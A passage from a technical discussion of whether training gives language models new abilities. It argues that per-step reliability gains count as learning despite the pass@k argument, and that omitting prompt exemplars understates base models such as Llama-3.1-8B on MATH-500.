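Reliability is also part of what people usually mean by ability. If a problem takes 20 steps and a base model gets each one right 70% of the time, it would solve the problem on about 0.08% of tries. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 95%, the model would succeed 36% of the time. A teacher would say that a student who improved that much had learned something. By the pass@k argument, however, training added nothing new, because the base model would probably solve the problem at least once in 5,000 tries.

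The prompt matters as much as the number of tries. Yue and colleagues left exemplars out to avoid giving the base models extra help, but without exemplars some base models perform far below their ability. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, solved almost no MATH-500 problems in Wang and colleagues' tests until the prompt contained exemplars. Such a model may fail a problem hundreds of times when given only the question, yet solve it quickly when the prompt includes a few exemplars.
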